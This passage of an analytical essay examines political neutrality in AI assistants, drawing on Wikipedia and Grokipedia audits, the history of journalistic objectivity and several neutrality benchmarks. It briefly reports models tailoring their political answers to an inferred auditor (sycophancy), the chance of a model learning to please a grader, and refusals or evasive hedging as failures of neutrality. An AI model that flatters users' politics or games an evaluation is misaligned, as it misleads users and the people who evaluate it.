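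These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that revision removes slant. People revise articles on prominent topics more often, and those articles may differ in other ways. The measure also relies on the background assumption that using a party's vocabulary means favouring the party. An article about the Civil Rights Act has to use the phrase "civil rights" whatever its author thinks. And an article that matches Britannica may still not be neutral, since experts can share a slant.

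Greenstein and Zhu's 2012 study also had different results. According to Wikipedia, they concluded that revision had not changed individual articles much, and that the average had moved towards the centre because newer articles contained opposing views. If one article leans 4 points left and another 4 points right, their average slant is zero, but someone who reads only one of them still gets a slanted account. In their 2018 study, they also measured the size of each article's slant regardless of direction, so opposite slants could not cancel out.

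Grokipedia, the rival to Wikipedia that Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, offers a different comparison because xAI's language model Grok writes all of it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, July 2026) audited both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four language models rated each article on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.

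| Model that rated the articles | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

The models disagreed so much about what counts as neutral that the percentages mean little on their own, but all four, including Grok, rated Wikipedia as more neutral than Grokipedia. The ratings also showed that Grokipedia favoured politicians from economically right-wing parties and was harder on those from parties that support gay rights, whom Wikipedia treated slightly more favourably.

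Vlahos and colleagues based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy, which might have given Wikipedia an advantage. When they removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles, 86 per cent of the ratings stayed exactly the same, so the wording of the definition probably does not explain the result. All four models may still have learned from their training text to associate Wikipedia's style with neutrality, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody has yet checked the ratings against those of human readers.

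The audit compares the two encyclopedias' articles, not the procedures that produced them, so it cannot show that Wikipedia did better because it has more critics. Vlahos and colleagues do not settle whether Grokipedia's slant came from Grok's training or xAI's instructions.

### Criticism of an assistant's answers

AI companies fall further short of Longino's conditions than Wikipedia does, partly because their products are harder to criticize publicly. Everybody can read and correct the same Wikipedia article, but an assistant gives each user a slightly different answer in private, so critics can't easily see what other people were told. Users can complain and researchers can publish tests, but there is no discussion page where both sides argue about the same answer and the company has to reply.

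Some companies have begun to invite criticism. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) reports that the company held feedback sessions with users and civil society organisations from across the political spectrum. According to OpenAI, the sessions exposed gaps and were informing its evaluations, which is a kind of uptake. But the announcement does not say which criticisms the company accepted or rejected, or why, so readers cannot tell whether it answered the participants or just listened to them.

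OpenAI does better on public standards because it publishes its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Users who dislike an answer can check whether the company intended it, but publishing the spec doesn't give people outside the company a way to change it.

A company could give outsiders more influence by letting them vote on its rules. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes Claude, trained an experimental model on rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. Voting prevents the company's staff from deciding everything and gives each participant an equal say. But equal votes are different from tempered equality, because a majority can win without answering the minority's objections. If 60 per cent of participants want an assistant to call a policy "common-sense reform", the vote does not make the phrase neutral.

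To get closer to Longino's conditions, a company could publish disputed answers with the objections to them and explain why it changed or kept each one. It could also let organisations on opposing sides choose their own representatives, instead of selecting the critics itself. These steps would take staff time and attract people who complain in bad faith, but the company could stop responding to critics who ignore its replies, as Longino allows.

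### Whether a single model can be objective

Perhaps a model could criticise its own answers if a developer instructed it to draft an answer, attack the draft from several political positions and then revise it. The philosopher Justin Biddle raised a similar possibility about people when he argued that Longino's theory isn't really social. He argued that the theory presupposes people who are completely open to criticism, and that such people could criticise their beliefs on their own. Eigi (2015), in *On the social nature of objectivity*, replies that even completely open people need a community for the kind of criticism that maintains objectivity.

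Eigi's reply seems right for models. A model that plays a landlord and then a tenant may find faults in its first draft, and the practice is worth adopting if it improves the answers. But the same training produced both characters, and neither can raise an objection that the training text left out. Imitating a landlord also does not fulfil a duty to include landlords.

Uptake of criticism is also a problem. Suppose a landlord objects that an assistant's description of rent control is loaded, and the assistant agrees and rewrites it. The next user may still get the old description, because a conversation does not normally change the underlying model. The assistant may also give in too easily, rewriting the description for the landlord and then changing it back for a tenant without weighing either objection against a standard. For criticism to have a lasting effect, the developer has to decide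 whether the landlord was right and, if so, change the model or its instructions.

In Longino's sense, then, objectivity belongs to the developer and its critics rather than to the model. We can still call a model's answers objective in a derivative sense, just as we might trust a textbook because scientists argued over its contents. Two models could give identical answers about rent control, one because tenants and landlords had spent a year contesting the wording and the other because a single employee happened to choose the same words. A reader would have more reason to trust the first model but could not tell the two apart from the answers alone.

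## The record of objectivity in journalism

Newspaper readers have a similar problem, because they see an article but not the work behind it. For about a century, American journalists have tried to earn readers' trust by being objective, although few people think reporters can rid themselves of opinions.

### How objectivity became a norm

Early American printers claimed to be neutral mainly to avoid blame. In *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, Schudson (2001) quotes Benjamin Franklin's 1731 argument that printers gladly serve writers on every side who pay them well. Printers also avoided local disputes. Only 34 of 1,900 items sampled from Franklin's newspaper touched on politics in Philadelphia or Pennsylvania. An AI assistant that declines to discuss elections is neutral in much the same way, by avoiding the subject.

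In the nineteenth century, most newspapers openly supported a party. As late as the 1890s, a Republican paper might call its own party's rallies "monster meetings" and not mention the Democrats' rallies. Editors boasted of their accuracy and saw no conflict between that and partisanship.

Historians often credit the telegraph with ending partisan reporting, because sending words was expensive and news agencies had to sell the same story to papers of both parties. Schudson doubts this explanation. One study of Wisconsin newspapers found that bias in campaign coverage did not fall as the share of stories arriving by wire rose from zero to 47 per cent, but fell sharply between 1880 and 1884, as the share rose to 89 per cent. The 1884 election was also unusual, because several leading Republican papers had abandoned their party's candidate.

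Another common explanation for objectivity is that publishers wanted readers from both parties. But daily readership grew from 3.5 million in 1880 to 33 million in 1920, which made many styles of journalism profitable, strident partisanship probably most of all. These explanations also account only for how reporters wrote, not for why they came to think they *ought* to write that way, since people can share a practice without thinking it wrong to depart from it.

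Schudson dates the norm of objectivity to the 1920s, when journalists wanted to distinguish themselves from press agents. The American government had used publicity to sell the First World War to the public, and by 1920 one critic had counted nearly a thousand "bureaus of propaganda" in Washington. The new national society of newspaper editors adopted a code calling for news reports to be free from "opinion or bias of any kind". Editors also used such rules to control junior reporters. In the 1930s, publishers used the norm to oppose trade unions, asking how a reporter who joined one could be objective.

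AI companies may have mixed motives too, such as not wanting to offend customers or governments. This is a reason to check whether a company still applies the standard of neutrality when it is inconvenient, but it does not make the standard a bad one.

### Lippmann's disciplined method

The American writer Walter Lippmann gave objectivity a more demanding meaning. Lippmann and Merz (1920) examined how the *New York Times*, which they chose for its reputation for accuracy, had covered the Russian Revolution. They found that it had reported 91 times that the Bolshevik government was near collapse. Lippmann and Merz thought the reporters and editors had seen what they hoped to see, and did not accuse them of lying.

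In *Liberty and the News*, published the same year, Lippmann proposed training reporters in the habits of scientists. He wanted them to believe a statement only as far as the evidence supported it, have a sense of probabilities and understand which facts were important. He also wanted every article to document its sources, so that readers could tell a reporter's findings from a press agent's handout.

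Streckfuss (1990) argues in *Objectivity In Journalism* that objective journalism was originally defined as a method to compensate for reporters' biases. This definition rested on the view that people cannot be objective. Freud and other psychologists had persuaded many intellectuals that people believe what they want to believe. Lippmann wanted reporters to serve no cause in their work, but this was a rule of conduct that someone with strong opinions could follow. He also did not expect the method to produce bland journalism. He and his allies were liberals who hoped that reliable facts would lead to social reform.

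By the time journalists commonly used the word "objectivity", around the end of the 1920s, it had lost this meaning. Many people came to think an objective reporter was one without views. Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel, who wrote a widely used textbook on journalism, call Lippmann's version the "lost meaning" of objectivity. They write, in a passage Jones quotes in *An Argument Why Journalists Should Not Abandon Objectivity*, that "the method is objective, not the journalist".

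In the argument from impossibility, critics say that objectivity is a false ideal because it would require journalists to be free of bias, and nobody is. Jones replies that journalists need objectivity *because* they are biased, and that rejecting it for falling short of perfect truth is like abolishing juries because they make mistakes. This answers the critics if objectivity is a method, but not if it means having no views.

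Jones's reply also assumes that a working method exists. Scientists can assign patients to treatments at random, but a reporter covering a revolution on a deadline has no method as powerful. Streckfuss searched the journals and textbooks of the 1920s and found no full debate about what the objective method should be. Without that debate, newsrooms developed their own routines.

### Routines that protect the newsroom

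In *A objectividade como ritual estratégico*, the Portuguese translation of an article on "strategic ritual", the American sociologist Gaye Tuchman (1972) describes the routines she observed at a large city newspaper. She uses "ritual" to mean a routine that has little bearing on its supposed purpose, and she calls newsroom rituals strategic because they protect reporters from criticism. Reporters worry about deadlines, libel suits and angry editors, and they can defend themselves by pointing to the procedures they followed.

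Suppose a senator says that the Soviet Union is ahead of America in developing a missile. The reporter cannot check this, but can truthfully report that the senator said it. To avoid seeming to favour the senator's party, the reporter asks the defence secretary, who belongs to the other party and says the claim is false. A congressman then attacks the secretary, a peace campaigner attacks them all, and the president's spokesman attacks the campaigner. Readers now have five unchecked claims, and the newspaper can say it took no side.

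Reporters also used quotations to express their own opinions. One reporter thought a federal attorney had been rude to a delegation protesting the killing of Black students. He questioned a priest about the meeting until the priest called the attorney's manner rude. The reporter later told Tuchman he had wanted the quotation so he would not have to say it himself.

Tuchman's evidence shows why journalists used these routines, not how well readers understood the articles. A routine that protects a newspaper can also help its readers. An editor handling a story about tenants whose building had no heating asked for more of them to be quoted because he feared trouble with the landlord. The extra quotes also made the story better supported. Under Tuchman's definition, a procedure can be a ritual even if it is the best way known to achieve its purpose, so calling balance a ritual does not prove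 that it is useless.

### Deciding what is controversial

Journalists have to decide that a question has two sides before they can balance them. In a 1986 book on media coverage of the Vietnam War, the scholar Daniel Hallin sorted subjects into three "spheres". In the sphere of legitimate controversy, reporters present both sides. In the sphere of consensus, they feel free to endorse what they assume everyone believes, and in the sphere of deviance, they ignore or condemn views that they think no reasonable person holds. Schudson gives local sport as an example of consensus, because readers of a Chicago newspaper would think it treacherous if it covered visiting basketball teams as warmly as the Chicago Bulls.

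Hallin's spheres explain how a newsroom can follow its rules of balance carefully and still be one-sided. It might give equal space to two plans for winning a war and none to people who oppose it. Developers draw the same boundaries when they decide which questions an assistant should answer directly and which call for several viewpoints. Fisher and colleagues did this when they preferred direct answers about universal rights.

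Journalists can also treat a settled question as controversial. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, studied reporting on global warming from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They sampled 636 of the 3,543 news articles they found. Of the 340 that discussed whether humans were contributing to the warming, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that they were and the view that the causes were entirely natural. Readers of these articles could reasonably have concluded that climate scientists were evenly divided, though they were much less divided than that.

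The study also examined 367 articles about how to respond to global warming. It classed 78 per cent of them as balanced between cautious or voluntary measures and urgent or compulsory ones, and counted this as bias too, on the ground that scientists agreed that compulsory action was necessary. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepts that the reporting of the science was a problem, but objects that the study confuses what the science says with what people ought to do. The objection is right. Scientists can estimate how much the earth will warm if emissions continue, but whether governments should force companies to cut them also depends on how people weigh present costs against harm to later generations. So only the 53 per cent figure is good evidence that balance misled readers.

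Later coverage was much more accurate. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) classified articles from 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

| How articles treated human causes of warming | 1988–2002 (340 articles) | 2005–2019 (2,662 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or emphasised them | 41% | 90% |
| Gave equal weight to natural causes | 53% | 6% |
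| Denied them or played them down | 6% | 4% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because the later study covered more countries and included letters and editorials. The later study found that coverage was less accurate in some conservative newspapers, such as Britain's *Daily Mail*. McAllister and colleagues point out that writers still cite the 2004 figures as evidence about current journalism.

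Wetts (2020), however, found that press releases opposing action on climate change received about twice as much coverage in three American newspapers as those calling for it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, she concluded that journalists "continue to provide 'false balance'" on the subject. Both findings can be true, since a newspaper might describe the causes of warming accurately and still give opponents of climate policy more publicity.

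### The dispute over objectivity since 2020

In 2020 Wesley Lowery, a reporter who had covered police shootings for the *Washington Post*, argued that mostly white reporters and editors had decided what counted as objective truth. He objected to phrases such as "officer-involved shooting" when journalists could write that the police had shot someone, and called for "moral clarity" instead. Kennedy's *And that's the way it isn't* reports that Lowery left the *Post* that year after clashing with its editor, Martin Baron, over Lowery's tweets.

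Leonard Downie, a former executive editor of the *Post*, later took a position closer to Lowery's. *Beyond Objectivity*, his 2023 report with Heyward, concludes that objectivity should no longer be a goal. They interviewed more than 75 news leaders and other journalists, and according to News Lab, they want to replace "outmoded" objectivity with better standards for "fair, fact-based reporting". Interviews can show what journalists think of the norm, but not whether news would be more accurate without it.

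Baron replied in 2023 that people expect judges and doctors to be objective and should expect the same of journalists. He defended the original meaning of objectivity, in which reporters investigate with an open mind and then report plainly what they found. A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the *New York Times*, made a similar case that year but preferred the word "independence", meaning a commitment to follow the facts wherever they lead.

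A commentary in the Taipei Times (2023) calls it nonsense for Downie to want truth without objectivity. That criticism is fair if objectivity means testing one's beliefs against evidence. But if it means giving both sides equal space, people can reject it and still pursue truth without contradicting themselves, as the climate coverage shows.

Much of the dispute is about the word "objectivity", since both camps want journalists to verify facts and neither defends false balance. They do disagree about whether reporters should keep their politics private, and about how far to trust a newsroom's judgment of what is settled. Baron and Sulzberger can say that reporters got the Russian Revolution wrong because they wanted one side to win, while Lowery can say that nobody in the newsroom noticed because they all wanted the same side to win. Lowery returned to the subject in *A Test of the News*,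 a 2023 essay in Columbia Journalism Review that has the same title as Lippmann and Merz's study.

Philosophers have continued the argument. Jagannathan and Morse (2026), in *News Journalism and the Principles of Objectivity*, divide objectivity into three principles: report just the facts, favour no side in a political debate, and avoid emotive language. Suppose a newspaper covers a government report showing job losses. It would violate the first principle by claiming without evidence that the government's policies caused the losses, the second by urging readers to vote for the opposition, and the third by calling the figures ruinous.

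Jagannathan and Morse argue that nobody can report just the facts, because journalists have limited space and must choose which facts are newsworthy. The philosopher Carrie Figdor thinks such choices can still be objective if journalists make them for reasons that anyone should accept. In *Is Objective News Possible?* she adds that quoting an official and an opponent is only one way to write a nonpartisan report, and not necessarily the best. Her standard suits some choices, such as leading with the best-sourced story, better than others. A reasonable landlord and a reasonable tenant may disagree about whether to lead with evictions or with falling investment in housing.

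Jagannathan and Morse would keep the three principles as rules of thumb, which journalists should set aside when they conflict with informing citizens or holding powerful people to account. They cite the 1950s, when reporters repeated Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations of communism, including some they knew to be false, because they thought objectivity barred them from assessing what he said. The example shows the danger of following a rule mechanically, but not that journalists had to give up the ideal, since some news organisations responded by emphasising verification more while still aiming at objectivity. If a newsroom can set neutrality aside for the sake of democracy, readers who distrust that newsroom will also want to know who decides when democracy requires it.

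### Due impartiality

The BBC has tried to write such judgments into its rules. Its editorial guidelines require "due" impartiality, meaning impartiality that is adequate and appropriate to the subject, the kind of programme and the audience's likely expectations. They do not require equal time for every view, or neutrality about basic democratic principles such as the right to vote. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that impartial coverage of climate change did not require including people who deny it.

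The BBC's rule of "due impartiality" is a sensible middle course between viewlessness and moral clarity. An assistant following it could state that humans are warming the planet and still present several positions on a carbon tax. Someone still has to decide what is "due" in each case, but the published rule gives critics a standard to hold the BBC to.

In November 2025, a newspaper published a memo by Michael Prescott, a former outside adviser to the BBC on editorial standards. Among other complaints, he pointed out that a BBC documentary broadcast more than a year earlier had joined two parts of a Donald Trump speech, spoken almost an hour apart, which made Trump seem to urge his supporters directly to violence. Prescott also complained that managers had not acted when his committee raised concerns. The BBC's director-general and its head of news resigned, and its chair apologised.

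### What developers can learn

Evidence from journalism suggests that keeping opinions out of a text does not make it neutral. The reporters who repeated McCarthy's accusations gave no opinion, and neither did the reporter who got a priest to call the attorney rude. An assistant that never says how it would vote can likewise favour one side in its choice of facts and words.

The history suggests, but does not establish, that developers should follow Lippmann and train assistants in a disciplined method, such as stating how strong the evidence is and where it comes from. Nobody in these debates measured whether reporters with Lippmann's habits wrote less slanted news than their colleagues.

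The danger of ritual is better supported, because Tuchman observed the routines in use, and Boykoff and Boykoff measured how balance could distort the news. Suppose an assistant ends its answers about both vaccines and rent control with "there are many perspectives on this issue". The sentence may protect the company from complaints, but it misleads people about vaccines and gives them no new information about rent control. Developers can look for rituals by checking whether an assistant's answers vary with the state of the evidence.

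Journalists also correct their errors in public, which is a precedent for publishing an assistant's disputed answers, as Longino's conditions would favour. Journalism's record supports this only weakly at best. Lippmann thought that a retraction seldom made up for the original harm. He wondered about "courts of honor" that could order a newspaper to publish a correction and decide how prominently it appeared, but was not sure they would work. The BBC's apology shows that an organisation with detailed rules can still take a year to admit a mistake.

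### Where the comparison breaks down

Boykoff and Boykoff could measure false balance because newspapers keep public archives. Conversations with an AI assistant are private, so researchers have to either persuade the company to share them or ask the assistant their own questions, which may differ from the ones users ask.

A newspaper also has many reporters, whose leanings may partly offset one another, and its readers can compare it with its rivals. A single model may answer millions of people, so any slant can recur in all their conversations. A model's consistency also makes it easier to correct, since one change can improve every later answer, but a bad correction spreads just as widely.

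Articles usually carry a reporter's name, so readers can learn whom to trust, and an editor can discipline a reporter who keeps getting things wrong. An assistant's answer has no byline, and a company may replace the model behind it within months, so a good record may be weak evidence about the next version. The fears Tuchman described are those of people with jobs to lose. In an AI company, the staff who write the rules and train the model have such fears, so they are the people to look to for the origin of its rituals.

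Finally, assistants adapt to the person they are talking to. A newspaper gives tenants and landlords the same account of rent control, so each group can see what the other has read. An assistant might give each group a different account that seems balanced to its readers. But someone who learns about the senator's missile claim from an assistant can ask which of the five statements anyone had checked, which a newspaper reader could not do.

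## How models are tested for neutrality

Researchers usually test an assistant by sending it their own questions and scoring the answers. They have to decide what a neutral answer would be before they can call one slanted. Five recent tests each use a different reference point for neutrality: the answer to the opposite request, a company's written rules, the perceptions of ordinary readers, equal approval from opposing camps, and standards drawn up by experts.

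### Why political quizzes lost favour

At first, researchers often gave models the quizzes that people take to find out their politics. In the Political Compass Test, a model rates its agreement with a list of statements, and its answers place it on a map with economic and social axes. Major models tended to come out as left-wing and libertarian.

These scores are unstable. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues showed that they shift substantially when researchers change the required answer format. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models tend to favour options in certain positions, and that their political answers can become statistically random once researchers correct for this.

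Models also adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models all leaned left on three standard tests, but their answers shifted sharply when the prompt presented the asker as a conservative Republican. A test score may therefore partly reflect what the model infers about the person giving the test.

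Even a stable score would be weak evidence about ordinary use, since few people ask an assistant multiple-choice questions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ten models, used both multiple-choice and written answers and treated the written ones as more realistic. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, add that nobody has argued that the zero point of a quiz is neutral. An assistant that always chose the middle option would get a perfect score but could still write better leaflets for one campaign than for the other.

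### Matching requests

A tester can ask a model for the same help on behalf of two opposing political sides and compare the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes such a test, called Paired Prompts. Neutrality here means equal treatment, so testers can judge each answer against the other without defining the political centre.

The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Among other things, they ask for persuasive essays, funny stories, reviews of the evidence and the model's own opinion. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers in three ways:

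- Even-handedness: whether both requests get helpful answers of similar depth, with similarly strong evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example with a sentence that begins "however".
- Refusals: whether the model declines to help.

Anthropic tested six models for even-handedness in November 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9 per cent.

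The models were not tested under quite the same conditions. Anthropic ran the Claude models with a system prompt (instructions a model reads before every conversation) that tells Claude to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic says system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so ChatGPT as people use it may not score the 89 that GPT-5 did.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent for even-handedness without a system prompt, against 94.9 for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. The gain in even-handedness came mainly from requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests that the model try to persuade the user. Newer models now score so close to the maximum that the test will not separate future models well unless Anthropic makes it harder.

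The score for opposing perspectives is hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46 per cent of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent. A higher score isn't always better, because a caveat that improves an analysis can spoil a persuasive essay. The score also doesn't show whether a model hedges equally for both sides. A model that hedges 40 answers out of 100 could be hedging 20 for each side or all 40 for one.

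Equal treatment is also the wrong standard for some questions of fact. Some of the prompts ask what research supports a position. If one position has thirty good studies behind it and the opposing one has three, an honest model will give a stronger answer to the user who asks about the first, and may lose marks for it.

Anthropic checked whether its results depended on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 about even-handedness on 94 per cent of pairs, and with GPT-5 on 92 per cent. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85 per cent of the time. But high agreement is easier to reach when most pairs pass. The six models' average score was about 90 per cent, and two graders who each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random would agree on 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The model graders agreed more often than that, but they may share mistakes because they learned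 from similar text.

The graders differed most over Llama 4. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was neutral in tone but said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. As a grader, Claude failed such pairs. How far Llama 4 trails the other models therefore depends partly on how severely the grader treats evasion.

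Anthropic lists further limits. The prompts mostly concern American politics, every topic counts equally however much voters care about it, and the test covers only one reply to one short request. The tester also decides how strict the test is. Anthropic points out that the more dimensions a tester checks, the fewer models will pass, and says it chose a "happy medium".

A model could score well on this test by putting the same slant into both halves of every pair. It might write equally good essays for and against rent control that both treat it as a question about landlords' profits. Tenants' groups who think it is about secure housing would have reason to complain, but a grader comparing the two essays would find nothing uneven.

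### A written standard

To catch slant that two answers share, a tester needs a standard from outside the answers. In October 2025, a month before Anthropic published its test, OpenAI had published one that uses the company's own written rules for objectivity. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) breaks departures from those rules into five "axes":

- User invalidation: the answer dismisses the user's political view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
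- User escalation: it takes up the user's stance and amplifies it.
- Personal political expression: it presents a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: it emphasises one side although the user did not ask for a one-sided answer.
- Political refusals: it declines to discuss a political question without a valid reason.

OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. On immigration, one user asks why the country pays for "racist border militarization", another complains that the country is "being invaded", and a neutral user asks how the border affects security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. GPT-5 then grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1.

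The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower than its predecessors. All the models did well on calm questions but worse on charged ones. The most common faults were stating opinions, covering one side more fully and escalating the user's language.

Charged liberal questions distorted the answers more than charged conservative ones. The models may agree more readily with liberals, or OpenAI's liberal questions could have been more provocative. Pairs of matching requests are better suited to settling this, because both requests can use nearly the same words.

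OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The company acknowledges that the figure is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. If one answer in a thousand were about politics, up to a tenth of the political answers could be biased without the total exceeding 0.01 per cent.

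Even OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero. The company's team created them to illustrate what its rules require and used them to check that the grader's scores made sense.

OpenAI attributes this to a strict rubric, and the design suggests several ways strictness could have that effect. The grader is told to list every relevant issue on each axis before giving a score, and anyone told to look for faults will usually find some. The axes can also conflict. If a user writes that the country is being invaded, questioning the word "invaded" may count as invalidation, while adopting it may count as escalation. Random errors can also raise the average score of a faultless answer but never lower it, because no score can fall below zero. If the grader gave such an answer 0 nine times and 0.2 once, the average would be 0.02.

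A test can rank models even if nothing gets a perfect score of 0, since 0.08 is still better than 0.12. But the scale alone doesn't determine when a model is good enough. An agency that accepted only a score of 0 would have to reject even the answers that OpenAI's team presents as good examples.

Zero on this scale works as a regulative ideal, but the reference answers are a more useful comparison. Suppose they averaged 0.05. A model at 0.06 would then be almost as good as the best its developer knew how to write, and more training might gain little. A model at 0.03 might have surpassed the reference answers, or it might have learned to write what the grader scores well, and someone would have to read its answers to find out which.

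OpenAI left web search out of the test. A model could therefore score well by answering fairly from memory, but still favour one side when it searches the web because it draws on that side's sources.

### How slanted readers find the answers

OpenAI's researchers think the public probably perceives more bias than their test detects, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had measured perceived bias earlier that year, counting an answer as neutral if readers saw no lean in it.

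*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a test in which 24 models from eight companies answered 30 political questions and more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Republicans saw a left slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats saw one in seven, though Republicans perceived a stronger slant.

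The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive part of this evidence. People with strong views tend to see even careful coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. This effect could explain why Republicans saw a left-wing slant, but it would lead Democrats to see a right-wing one.

Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. Their average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, but readers rated its models second for left-wing slant. A developer's advertised aim was evidently a poor guide to how readers saw its models.

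In one answer, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued that America should abolish the death penalty because everyone deserves a second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or whether the penalty deters crime, and readers saw it as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, readers found the answers less slanted and of higher quality, and were more willing to trust them. A Google model's neutral answer gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

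Hall accepts that perception is an imperfect measure. Readers may see a correct statement as biased or a false one as neutral, and Hall thinks some facts and principles should outweigh perceptions of slant. A more cautious assistant may also reinforce the status quo.

Readers who rate answers for neutrality cannot notice that an answer omits an argument they have never heard. Tenants and landlords, for example, might both find an answer about rent control fair although it never mentions public housing. The answers that readers considered neutral also used words such as "careful", "complex" and "balance" more often, so a model could score well by adding these words to an answer with such an omission.

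### Maximum equal approval

An answer can also seem free of slant because it is useless to everyone, and Stray and colleagues give refusals as an example. Their own standard, maximum equal approval, requires people on opposing sides to approve of an answer at an equal rate, and that rate to be as high as possible. Stray (2025) first proposed the idea in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* as a way to quantify Wikipedia's policy that the main parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views fairly.

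Stray considered the simpler rule that an assistant should never change anyone's political views. A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but that model would have to withhold any fact or argument that would persuade them. Under maximum equal approval, an answer may change minds as long as both sides accept it as fair.

Finding the neutral answer takes two steps. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval of an answer, y, to a request, x. First, discard every answer that another one dominates, counting each side's approval as a dimension. The remaining answers form the "Pareto frontier", P(x). Then choose the answer on the frontier that comes closest to pleasing both sides equally:

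y\* = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, for y in P(x)

Here "arg min" means the answer that makes the gap smallest. Suppose that tenants and landlords judge five answers to a question about rent control, with these invented approval rates:

| Answer | Tenants | Landlords | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for rent control | 80% | 35% | 45 | Yes |
| Gives the best case for each side | 68% | 66% | 2 | Yes |
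| Gives a vague summary of both sides | 55% | 55% | 0 | No |
| Refuses to answer | 20% | 20% | 0 | No |
| Argues against rent control | 40% | 78% | 38 | Yes |

The vague summary and the refusal have no gap, but the first step eliminates them because both groups prefer the answer that gives the best case for each side. That answer then wins with a gap of 2.

In theory there is exactly one winner. Small changes of wording can shift approval slightly towards either side, so the frontier should be close to a continuous line. One side's approval falls along this line as the other's rises, so the two must be equal at a single point. With only a few answers to choose from, the winner can depend on how balance is measured. If the frontier held one answer with approval rates of 80 and 62 per cent and another with 60 and 66, the second would have the smaller gap, but the first would have the higher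 minimum approval, at 62 per cent against 60. Stray and colleagues tried alternative measures on their data and got similar results.

The study covers 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, the researchers adapted ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph from each perspective and a closing sentence about trade-offs. This produced 1,600 answers. Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

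Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale on which "strongly disagree" is 0, "agree" is 0.75 and "strongly agree" is 1, so a score of 0.68 doesn't mean that 68 per cent of people approved.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval |
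|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

The balanced answer came closest on 12 of the 20 issues. The result could have been different, because one side might have trusted AI less or thought the answer put its arguments weakly. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, so people who disagree about a policy can often approve of the same answer about it.

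The usual answers of four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives, which fits the slant that readers perceived in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study. Grok's answers pleased both groups almost equally on average, but only because differences on individual issues largely cancelled out. They pleased liberals more on some issues, including abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives more on others, including deportation and taxing the wealthy. Liberals also liked Grok's answers less than any other model's.

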